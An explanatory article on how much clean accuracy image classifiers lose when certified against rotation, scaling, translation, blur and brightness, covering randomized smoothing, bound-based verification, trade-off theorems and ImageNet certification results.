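# How much clean accuracy is lost when image classifiers are certified against rotation, scaling and similar transformations

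## Clean accuracy, certificates and the two kinds of perturbation

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Researchers mostly test classifiers on three collections of labelled images: MNIST, small grey pictures of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes; and ImageNet, larger photographs in a thousand classes. Networks that do well on these images can still fail when an image is altered slightly, whether by a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice or by a tilt of the camera. A certified classifier comes with a mathematical guarantee that, for a given image, no change within a stated set will alter its answer.

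Classifiers with a guarantee against small pixel changes usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. It is less clear whether guarantees against rotation, scaling, translation, blur and brightness changes have the same effect, partly because "accuracy" can refer to several different quantities.

### Three accuracies and a difference

Suppose a test set holds ten images, and the changes to guard against are all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. There are two networks of the same architecture. One, the undefended model, had ordinary training, aimed only at accuracy on ordinary data. The other is certified. They do as follows:

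| Images | Undefended model, unaltered image | Certified model, unaltered image | Certified model, after the attacks tried | Certificate for ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right | right | yes |
| 6 | right | right | right | no |
| 7–8 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

Clean accuracy, which some papers call "benign", "natural" or "standard" accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. The certified model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a certified accuracy of 50%. Certified accuracy requires correctness as well as stability because a stable answer can be wrong. For example, a program that returns "7" for every image gives the same answer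 under any rotation, but its certified accuracy is only the share of sevens in the test set.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still gets right after the attacks that someone tried, such as a search through a few hundred random angles. In the table it is 60%, while certified accuracy is 50%. The difference is image 6, which no attack broke and no proof covers. The search may have missed a harmful angle, or the proof method may be too crude to show that none exists. The toy model's true robust accuracy is therefore either 50% or 60%. *SoK*, a survey of certified defences (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes attacks as approaching the true robustness from above and certificates as approaching it from below. Empirical robust accuracy can never fall below certified accuracy for the same model and the same set of changes.

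The loss in clean accuracy is the undefended model's clean accuracy minus the certified model's, in percentage points. Here it is 90 − 80 = 10 points. The 30-point gap between the certified model's own clean and certified accuracy is a separate measure, the share of images that are classified correctly but not certified. Either figure can be large when the other is small.

### Norm-bounded perturbations and semantic transformations

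An image is represented as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Researchers usually scale these numbers so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. An MNIST image has 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. It is norm-bounded if its size stays under a limit ε. Size is commonly measured in one of three ways. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (straight-line distance), and the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Within the limit, the attacker can change every number independently of the rest.

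An l2 perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 grey levels (the whole range), 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

A semantic transformation gives the attacker far less freedom. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) write it as a function φ(x, α) that takes an image x and a parameter α and returns a new image. For rotation, α is an angle; for translation, a pair of shifts; and for brightness, an amount added to every pixel. The attacker can only choose α from a permitted set S. A certificate for a classifier h at the image x is a proof that h(φ(x, α)) = h(x) for every α in S. S should include only values of α that leave the image's true label unchanged. For example, it can include a 10-degree rotation for a picture of a car, but not a 180-degree rotation for a 6,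 which would turn it into a 9.

Even a strong norm-bounded certificate does not take care of rotations and shifts, because a shift of one pixel can produce a large l2 or l∞ distance. Consider a 28 by 28 grey image whose left fourteen columns are black and whose right fourteen are white. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling the empty column with black changes only the fifteenth column, where 28 pixels go from 1 to 0. The picture still shows the same thing, but the l2 distance between the two images is √28, about 5.3, and the l∞ distance is 1, the maximum possible. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph with the same sharp edge, the one-pixel shift changes 672 numbers and the l2 distance is about 26.

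A classifier can't be certified against every perturbation of l2 size up to 5.3 without getting some digits wrong. A perturbation of that size can turn any 28 black pixels white, for example in a bar two pixels thick and fourteen long, and a bar like that across the top of a 1 makes it a 7. If the classifier's answer stayed constant that far around the 1, it would get the 7 wrong. The limit on the radius is even lower with the l∞ norm. As Li, Xie and Li point out, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey at a radius of 0.5.

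Changing the brightness causes the same problem, even though it moves no edges. Adding 0.4 to every pixel of a 28 by 28 image changes it by 11.2 in l2 norm, but the digit is still easy to read.

Rotating an image by 10 degrees moves an edge ten pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels, so a norm certificate of any realistic size covers only tiny angles. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) starts from this limitation. One can still cover a wider range of angles by cutting it into very many small intervals and bounding the pixel change within each, which according to Li, Xie and Li is the core of most methods for certifying semantic transformations.

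There is also reason to hope that such certificates might reduce clean accuracy only slightly. All the rotations of one image form a single curve in a space of 784 or more dimensions. The curve runs far from the original image, but it is one-dimensional, whereas a norm ball extends in every direction and contains many images that no camera would produce. Requiring a classifier to stay constant along the curve is much less restrictive than requiring it to stay constant throughout a ball that reaches as far.

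### Rotating a grid of pixels

A rotated photograph on a computer is an estimate, and certificates have to deal with the error in it. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, set out the computation. For each pixel position in the new image, the program works backwards to the point of the old image that ends up there. With positions (u, v) counted from the centre and an angle θ, the source point is

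(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ).

For scaling by a factor λ, the source point is (u/λ, v/λ). A source point nearly always falls between pixels, so the program has to estimate its brightness. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. If the point lies a fraction s of the way across the square between the four pixels and a fraction t of the way up, the weights are (1−s)(1−t), s(1−t), (1−s)t and st, which sum to 1.

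For example, with a rotation of 15 degrees, the source point for the pixel ten pixels to the right of the centre is (9.66, −2.59). The new pixel is a blend of four old ones, with weights of about 0.20, 0.39, 0.14 and 0.27.

Some source points, typically those for the corners, fall outside the old image, so the program needs a padding rule to fill them in. Black padding sets the missing pixels to 0, reflection padding mirrors the image at its border, and a third variant repeats the border pixels. For rotation, *TSS* (Li and colleagues) blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so that the corners cause no sudden jumps. The padding rule is part of the definition of φ, so two papers that both certify "rotation by up to 30 degrees" may be certifying slightly different transformations.

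Because of the averaging, two rotations in a row do not give the same image as one rotation by the combined angle. A single row of pixels shows the effect. Shifting 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel, interpolating between neighbours, gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, whereas one shift by a whole pixel would have given 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Shifting the first result back to the left by half a pixel gives 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0 instead of the original row. The same happens with rotation in two dimensions, so an image turned twice by 15 degrees differs slightly but visibly from one turned once by 30 degrees.

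In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) distinguish individual from distributional guarantees. An individual guarantee holds for the image a classifier actually receives, which an attacker may already have altered. A distributional guarantee, such as certified accuracy on a test set, is computed beforehand from unaltered images and interpreted as an average for similar images. If the attacker's changes are norm-bounded, an individual guarantee only requires proving that the classifier's answer is constant in a ball around the received image, since the original lies in that ball. Checking all rotations of the received image is not enough to give the same guarantee against rotation, because rotating an altered image back does not restore the original.

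Some semantic transformations don't have this defect. Blurring an image twice with Gaussian filters is the same as blurring it once with a wider one, whose squared radius is the sum of the other two. Whole-pixel translations also combine into a single translation if the image is padded by reflection, but with black padding, any pixels shifted past the edge are lost. *TSS*, by Li and colleagues, calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with another parameter.

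Brightness is resolvable as long as nothing caps pixel values at 1. Yang and colleagues include this cap in their definition, as a real display would, so a pixel of 0.8 that is brightened by 0.4 and then darkened by 0.4 ends at 0.6 instead of returning to 0.8.

### Certificates by random sampling

Randomized smoothing is the most widely applicable way to obtain a certificate, because it does not depend on the network's internal structure. It turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g, and the certificate applies to g, not to f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

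Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most frequent class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation of x whose l2 size is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. A more lopsided vote of 0.99 to 0.01 raises R to 1.16.

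The proof is short when there are only two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier f is known only to return class A on a share p_A of the original cloud, so the proof uses the classifier with that property whose share of A drops most after the move. This worst-case classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of δ. That share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. No larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

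Nobody knows p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate for an image is false. When the vote is too close, the procedure abstains, and an abstention counts as an error. Sampling also limits the provable radius to about 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. At σ = 1, that is less than the 5.3 that the one-pixel shift requires.

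For resolvable transformations, randomizing the parameter α instead of the pixels avoids this problem. Fischer and colleagues showed that the same formula then holds, with R in units of the parameter (pixels of shift, for instance), whenever the parameters of successive transformations add. Rotation and scaling don't meet this condition because of interpolation, so their certificates still need pixel noise.

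### Certificates by computing bounds

A deterministic certificate involves no sampling and no probability of error. For rotation, it starts with each pixel's brightness as a function of the angle, a wavy curve that can have kinks where the source point crosses from one square of pixels into the next, as *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) illustrates. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, enclose each curve between two straight lines, one below it and one above it over the whole range of angles. A verifier then carries such bounds through the network layer by layer (the methods that need the least computation carry only an interval for each number) until it has a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score. If the lower bound is higher than all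 the upper bounds, no angle in the range can change the answer. The enclosure always contains some images that are not rotations of the original, so the check can fail even when no angle in the range changes the answer. Cutting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

### Which model to subtract from, and at what radius

The loss in clean accuracy is the undefended model's accuracy minus the certified model's, so it depends on both models. If the toy certified model, at 80%, is compared with a larger undefended network that classifies all ten images correctly, the loss doubles from 10 points to 20 although the certified model is the same. Holding the architecture fixed, as Li and colleagues do in *TSS*, removes the most obvious distortion, but the two models may still differ in how long they trained, the data they started from and how well they were tuned.

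Certifying an image by sampling is slow, so evaluations commonly use only 500 images. At that size, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A drop of one or two points is therefore hard to distinguish from no drop, unless both models were run on the same images and the paper reports which images they disagree on.

A comparison between two defences also needs a stated radius, meaning the size of the set of changes that the guarantee covers. Suppose one defence has a clean accuracy of 80% and a certified accuracy of 50% for rotations up to 30 degrees, while another has 85% and 70% for rotations up to 10 degrees. These figures don't show which defence is better, because the second guarantee covers a much smaller range of rotations and the second defence's certified accuracy at 30 degrees is unknown. A guarantee for a radius of zero requires no loss of clean accuracy,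 because any undefended model already satisfies it.

Comparing certificates across different kinds of perturbation is harder still, because the radii have different units: degrees for rotation, a ratio for scaling, pixels for translation and l2 distance for pixel noise. No conversion makes 30 degrees of rotation equal in strength to an l2 radius of 0.5. Any claim that rotation certificates reduce clean accuracy more or less than norm certificates therefore applies only to the particular radii being compared.

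## Theorems on whether robustness must lower accuracy

A certified model may lose clean accuracy because of its training or its certificate, in which case a better method could remove the loss. The loss may also be unavoidable because no classifier is both as accurate as the undefended model and as robust as the guarantee requires. Theorems can distinguish these cases because they cover every classifier, including ones that nobody knows how to train. The necessary loss is the clean accuracy lost even by the most accurate classifier that meets the guarantee.

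### One strong feature and many weak ones

For norm-bounded perturbations, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness must lower accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone gives only 95% accuracy, so a more accurate classifier must use the weak features.

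An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, barely changes. In general, the worst attack changes a weak feature's average contribution from η to η − ε. This is negative when ε is above η, so any weight a linear classifier puts on the weak features pushes it toward the wrong label under this attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained against attacks stronger than 2η gives the weak features no weight at all, so its accuracy is 95% with or without an attack.

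A cleverer classifier does no better. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a strong feature of +1 has weak features centred on −0.03. An unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong follows exactly the same distribution, so any classifier must treat the two alike. Let e be the share that it gets wrong among unaltered inputs with a misleading strong feature, and f the share that it gets wrong among all other unaltered inputs. Then

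clean error = 0.05e + 0.95f, and accuracy under this attack = 0.95e + 0.05f.

Robust accuracy is never more than 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the problem itself. The necessary loss of clean accuracy is still moderate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature loses about five points of clean accuracy and keeps 95% accuracy under attack.

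### Are real image classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that real images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It calls classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes lie at least 2r apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is then perfectly accurate, even when an attacker moves the input by less than r. The moved image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

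They then measured the l∞ distances in standard data sets. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet with classes grouped into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". For this set, they left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

| Data set | Usual attack size ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
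|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is well above what the theorem requires, but this does not justify the conclusion by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Points in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually far apart, whatever their labels. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples from the problem with 10,000 weak features. The l∞ distance between two of them is the largest of some 10,000 random differences, and even the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4 apart. That is far more than the 0.12 the theorem requires, even though the trade-off provably exists in this problem.

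Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out that the normal distributions in that problem have unlimited tails, so the classes overlap even when a sample looks separated. They also acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and don't establish perfect accuracy on all images of the same kind. The measurements therefore can't show whether the classes of real images also overlap or are fully separate.

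*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) contains a simpler argument. Researchers usually choose perturbations too small for a person to notice, so a person classifies the altered image as well as the original and is therefore an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. The human example shows that accuracy up to the human level is compatible with robustness to imperceptible changes. It remains open whether the last few points of accuracy, above the human level, are also compatible with it.

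There is also evidence that much of the loss in practice comes from poor generalization, which is a different problem from the one in the construction with strong and weak features. In adversarial training, the network learns from the worst altered copies of images that an attack can find. On CIFAR-10, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that a network trained this way correctly classified 99.84% of the unaltered training images but only 83.51% of the test images. The undefended network correctly classified 100% of the training images and 93.81% of the test images.

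### Transformations that leave the label alone

For rotation, brightness and the like, there is a short proof that the necessary cost is zero, provided that the transformation tells nothing about the label. The orbit of an image is the set of all its allowed transformed versions, including the image itself. Suppose that the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x), is the same for every image in an orbit. The most accurate classifier possible, known as the Bayes classifier, answers with the most probable label, h*(x) = argmax P(y | x), and breaks ties by a fixed rule. For every allowed parameter α,

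h*(φ(x, α)) = argmax P(y | φ(x, α)) = argmax P(y | x) = h*(x).

So h* already gives the same answer along the whole orbit, and no classifier has a higher clean accuracy.

P(y | x) is undefined for images that never occur, and a photograph rotated by 7 degrees and interpolated may be one of them. A classifier can give such images the original's label without affecting clean accuracy. Robustness conflicts with accuracy only when two images with different best labels share a transformed version.

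The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to rotation, and replacing the orbits with norm balls gives the theorem about separated classes. Raghunathan and colleagues state a single condition, constant label probabilities, and list small rotations, horizontal flips, brightness changes and small norm-bounded perturbations as cases of it. The classification problem with 10,000 weak features violates the condition, because subtracting 0.06y from the weak features changes which label is more probable. The condition stays believable for transformations over a useful range, but not for norm balls that extend equally far from the image.

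### Where the premise fails

The digits 6 and 9 are the standard counterexample. If orbits divide the images into groups that don't overlap, the necessary cost for a classifier that is constant on every orbit is

E[max P(y | x)] − E[max P(y | orbit of x)],

where E is the average over images and the maximum is over labels. Suppose that sixes and nines each make up 10% of the images, that every 9 is a 6 turned upside down, and that the other digits are never ambiguous. A classifier that ignores all rotations must give both digits the same answer, so its clean accuracy is at most 90%.

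When rotation is limited to a range of angles, the conflict begins at ±90 degrees rather than 180, because a 6 turned 90 degrees one way and a 9 turned 90 degrees the other way are the same picture. At ±30 degrees, the rotated sixes and rotated nines are still far apart. Even at ±90 degrees, a classifier could keep its full clean accuracy without being robust on sixes and nines, but its certified accuracy would be lower.

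Collisions also occur when a transformation destroys information. *TSS* blackens the corners of a rotated square image, which make up about 21% of its area. Two images that differ only in their corners have identical rotated versions, so a robust classifier has to ignore the corners. This lowers accuracy very little on MNIST, where the digits sit in the middle, but the corners of a photograph may show background that helps to identify the object.

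Scaling an image up or down loses information. Enlarging it by 20% pushes about 31% of it out of the frame, and shrinking it by 20% leaves 64% as many pixels for the same content. If two classes differ only in a fine texture, shrunken images of the two may be identical.

*Provable Robust Learning Based on Transformation-Specific Smoothing* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020), an early draft of *TSS*, separates transformations that can be undone by another transformation of the same kind from those that can't. Under its definitions, brightness, contrast and translation changes can be undone this way, while blur, rotation and scaling can't. A transformation that can be undone destroys no information in the image. The distinction depends on idealized definitions, though, since capping pixel values makes brightening irreversible.

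Nobody knows P(y | x) for photographs, so the formula can't be used to calculate the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But it suggests that the unavoidable loss should be small for rotations of a few degrees and grow as the range of angles widens.

The proof also assumes that the network can represent h*, which a very simple model may not be able to do. For example, the images might be rings of four pixels, with class A always showing 1, 1, 0, 0 and class B always showing 1, 0, 1, 0. A linear classifier, which adds up the weighted pixels and compares the sum with a threshold, can tell them apart by the second pixel alone. But it can't be right for all four cyclic shifts of each pattern. Over the four shifts, every pixel is on twice for A and twice for B, so the scores add up to the same total for both classes, and A's scores can't all be above the threshold while B's are all below it.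 Every linear classifier therefore loses accuracy under this requirement, even though the label doesn't depend on the shift and the Bayes classifier loses none.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains why real networks lose accuracy, because deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. That is a good reason to study sufficiently large models trained on too little data.

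### What averaging over a group does

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, worked out one way in which known symmetries help. A group is a set of transformations that contains every combination of its members and a reversal for each one. Rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are an example. Assume that a transformed image is exactly as likely to turn up as the original. Replacing any quantity f(x) by its average over the orbit of x then leaves the overall mean unchanged and removes the part of the variance that lies within orbits:

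variance of f = variance of the orbit averages + average variance within an orbit.

For example, let f be 1 and 3 on the two members of one orbit, and 5 and 7 on the two members of another, all equally likely. These values have mean 4 and variance 5. The orbit averages, 2 and 6, have the same mean but variance 4. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies the result to a classifier's loss, the penalty for errors that training tries to minimize. If f is that loss, averaging it over orbits makes an estimate of the mean loss from n training images as precise as an ordinary estimate from 1.25n. Training on transformed copies of images, known as augmentation, approximates this averaging.

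This assumption is much stronger than assuming that transformations leave labels unchanged, because it concerns how often images occur. It fails for photographs of cars, most of which are upright. If only the first member of each orbit occurs in the example, the true mean of f is 3 but averaging gives 4, so averaging adds bias while lowering variance. This bias need not hurt a flexible enough network with plenty of data, because a classifier that is right on every image minimizes the loss with or without averaging. With less capacity or less data, fitting tilted cars can worsen the fit to upright ones.

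Rotations within ±30 degrees don't form a group either, because two 20-degree turns make a 40-degree turn, which is outside the range. Interpolation also prevents a reverse turn from restoring the original image. The theorem applies exactly to flips and quarter turns of a square image, but only by analogy to most transformations that researchers certify.

### Correct extra data that raises the error

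Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra training data can make a model less accurate even if every label is correct and a perfect model exists. Their setting is linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose three independent inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ have mean 0, and the target is exactly x₁ + x₃. The training set holds one example, (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Infinitely many sets of weights fit it, so the model is overparameterized. The usual rule is to pick the weights with the smallest l2 norm, which give the prediction x₃. This prediction is off by x₁, so if x₁ has variance 1, the mean squared error is 1.

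Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0). Its correct target is also 1, so it could stand for a transformed copy of the first. The smallest weights that fit both examples give

½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃,

which is off by ½x₁ − ½x₂. If x₂ has variance 9, the mean squared error is (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. One more correct example has raised the error from 1 to 2.5. The model had to explain the new target somehow, and the preference for small weights made it divide the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. The weight on x₂ should be zero, and x₂ varies a great deal in ordinary data.

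The general theorem expresses the improvement from the extra data as

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that the extra data reveals, and w is the part that stays hidden. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0), which gives 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, an increase in error.

The same theorem shows that extra data can't raise the error if all inputs have the same variance. With a variance of 1 for x₂, the second example would have halved the error to 0.5. The error also can't rise if the examples together determine all the weights, because the model is then exactly right. The loss therefore comes from scarce data and disappears once there is enough.

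Raghunathan and colleagues found that adding labelled CIFAR-10 images narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary training and adversarial training against l∞ perturbations. This fits poorly with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Their theory predicts that some loss remains even with unlimited data. Experiments on finite data sets cannot settle what happens in that limit, and both mechanisms may be at work.

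Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to keep a robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression with squared error, this method never raises the error on unaltered inputs above that of the ordinary model and still achieves the lowest possible error under perturbation. They also report that it made neural networks more accurate on both unaltered and rotated CIFAR-10 images. The theorem cannot be used to estimate how many points of accuracy a deep classifier might lose or regain.

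### Robustness to shifts and to pixel changes together

Robustness to a transformation and robustness to norm-bounded perturbations can conflict even when each alone requires no loss of accuracy. Suppose that every image is grey (0) apart from one dot, which is white (+1) in class A and black (−1) in class B. If the dot is always in the centre, the two images are 2 apart in l2 norm, so a classifier can classify both correctly and be robust up to a radius of 1.

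If the classifier must also be unaffected by the dot's position, it has to separate a white dot in one place from a black dot in another. These images are only √2 apart, so the largest radius it can guarantee for all shifted images is about 0.71. A linear classifier has to respond to a dot at any of the d pixels, and its largest possible radius is much smaller, at 1/√d, or 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

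In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a network more sensitive to position by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, while robust accuracy under l∞ attacks, already only 0.06% on average, fell to zero. But the insertion at least doubled the width of the images, and the network's first layer moves across them in steps of two pixels, so it sampled the original image more finely. This may account for part of the gain, so the experiment is weak evidence that ignoring position lowers accuracy.

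The combination matters because certificates for rotation and scaling that rely on random sampling still need pixel noise. In their early draft, Li and colleagues prove that more noise leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. Let G(σ) be the set of all smoothed classifiers obtainable with noise level σ, each described by the class probabilities it assigns. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₂, then G(σ₁) contains every classifier in G(σ₂) and some that are not in G(σ₂).

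This is because noise of level σ₂ is the sum of two independent noises, one of level σ₁ and one of level √(σ₂² − σ₁²). Smoothing a base classifier at σ₂ is therefore the same as adding the second noise to the classifier and then smoothing it at σ₁, so any smoothed classifier obtainable at the higher level is also obtainable at the lower one. The reverse fails because smoothing at level σ limits how steeply a class probability can change, to at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of l2 distance, or about 1.6 at σ = 0.25 and 0.4 at σ = 1.

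It follows that the best possible clean accuracy can't rise with the noise level, though it may stay the same. If a flat boundary separates two classes, for example, more than half of the noisy copies of any image fall on the image's own side at every noise level, so smoothing doesn't change any predictions. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which depends on the shape of the classes.

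Parameter smoothing, which randomizes the transformation itself, offers a stronger guarantee about accuracy. If the base classifier gives each image the same label under every shift that can be sampled, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged at every noise level. With reflection padding, a classifier that is robust to translation without any loss of accuracy therefore keeps its full clean accuracy after smoothing. This guarantee does not extend to rotation and scaling, because the pixel noise can change labels even when the base classifier labels every rotated image correctly.

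## How the certificate itself creates a cost

A smoothed classifier bases its answer on random copies of an image, so its clean accuracy depends on how much those copies differ from the original. The certificate sets a minimum for that difference. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Certifying a change of size α therefore requires

p_A > Φ(α/σ).

The network must give the winning label to more than this share of the copies. For a fixed α, a higher σ lowers the required share but makes the copies harder to recognise. The loss in clean accuracy depends on what σ measures, such as pixels of shift or noise on every pixel.

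### Shifting a photograph by up to 100 pixels

For translation, σ is measured in pixels. Li and colleagues draw a random horizontal and a random vertical shift for each copy, round both to whole pixels and pad by reflection. The copies contain no pixel noise, so the network only has to recognise shifted photographs.

The number of copies sets the limit of about 4σ on the provable radius. If the true share for the winning label is p, all 100,000 copies get that label with probability p^100,000. Setting this equal to the permitted error probability of 0.1% gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Even a unanimous vote can't prove a larger p_A. Φ⁻¹ of this value is about 3.81, so the radius can't exceed 3.81σ, which is 76 pixels at σ = 20 and 114 pixels at σ = 30.

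The results on ImageNet fit this limit. For shifts of up to 100 pixels, Li and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 0.0% at σ = 20 and 50.0% at σ = 30. The network's clean accuracy at σ = 20 was 70.0%, but its certified accuracy was zero because no vote could have proved a radius of 100 pixels.

At σ = 30 the proof is possible, but the required share is Φ(100/30), or 99.957%. After the allowance for sampling error, the network can mislabel at most 23 of the 100,000 copies. At 110 pixels it can mislabel only two, yet 46.8% of the photographs passed. So nearly all the photographs with a certificate for 100 pixels had an almost unanimous vote.

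The certificate's strictness lowers certified accuracy much sooner than clean accuracy. A photograph with a 90% vote for the right label counts as correct, but at σ = 30 its certificate covers only shifts of up to 38 pixels. Clean accuracy falls only if the random shifts make a wrong label win the vote, or if training on shifted images has made the network worse.

Translation can also be certified without smoothing, by running the network on every whole-pixel shift of length 100 or less. There are only 31,417 of these, so the check takes fewer runs than the 100,000 random copies used in smoothing, and it has no probability of error. When Li and colleagues applied it to their own trained networks, certified accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 50.0% for smoothing. An image fails the check if the network misclassifies even one shift, whereas a vote can still be right despite a few mistakes.

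### Blur, brightness and contrast

Blur needs a different random distribution because its parameter, the squared radius of the filter, can't be negative. Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution with some mean m. If an attacker has already blurred the image by α, every further random blur brings the total to α or more. Only the part of the original distribution above α then says anything about the attacked image, and that part has a share of e^(−α/m). In the worst case, all the network's mistakes fall within it. The right label still wins there if the mistakes make up less than half of it, so the requirement is

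p_A > 1 − ½e^(−α/m).

The table compares the two requirements with the certified accuracies that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

| Guarantee | Random alteration | Share of votes required | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up to 100 pixels | σ = 20 | 99.99997% (unprovable) | 0.0% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | σ = 30 | 99.957% | 50.0% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | σ = 40 | 99.4% | 55.4% |
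| Blur up to squared radius 36 | mean 5 | 99.963% | 0.0% |
| Blur up to squared radius 36 | mean 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% |
| Blur up to squared radius 36 | mean 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% |

Blur with mean 5 and translation with σ = 30 have almost the same requirement, but half the photographs met it for translation and none did for blur. A likely reason is that only 75 in 100,000 random blurs exceed a squared radius of 36. The network's training used the same distribution, so it was trained on very few of the images that decide the certificate. Heavy blur also destroys detail, while a shifted photograph keeps most of its content. The sampling limit doesn't explain the difference, since a unanimous vote at mean 5 would prove a squared radius of 44.

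Brightness changes are much easier to certify. With random brightness changes of σ = 0.4, the winning class needs only 84% of the vote to guarantee the result for changes of up to 0.4 either way. Pixel noise would be impractical for this. *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, the slides of a talk by Li, Weber and colleagues on their method, calculates that brightening an ImageNet photograph by just 0.1 moves it about 38.7 in l2 norm. Covering that distance with 100,000 noisy copies would take σ above 10, more than ten times the range from black to white. The distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels, but the vote required for smoothing over brightness doesn't depend on image size.

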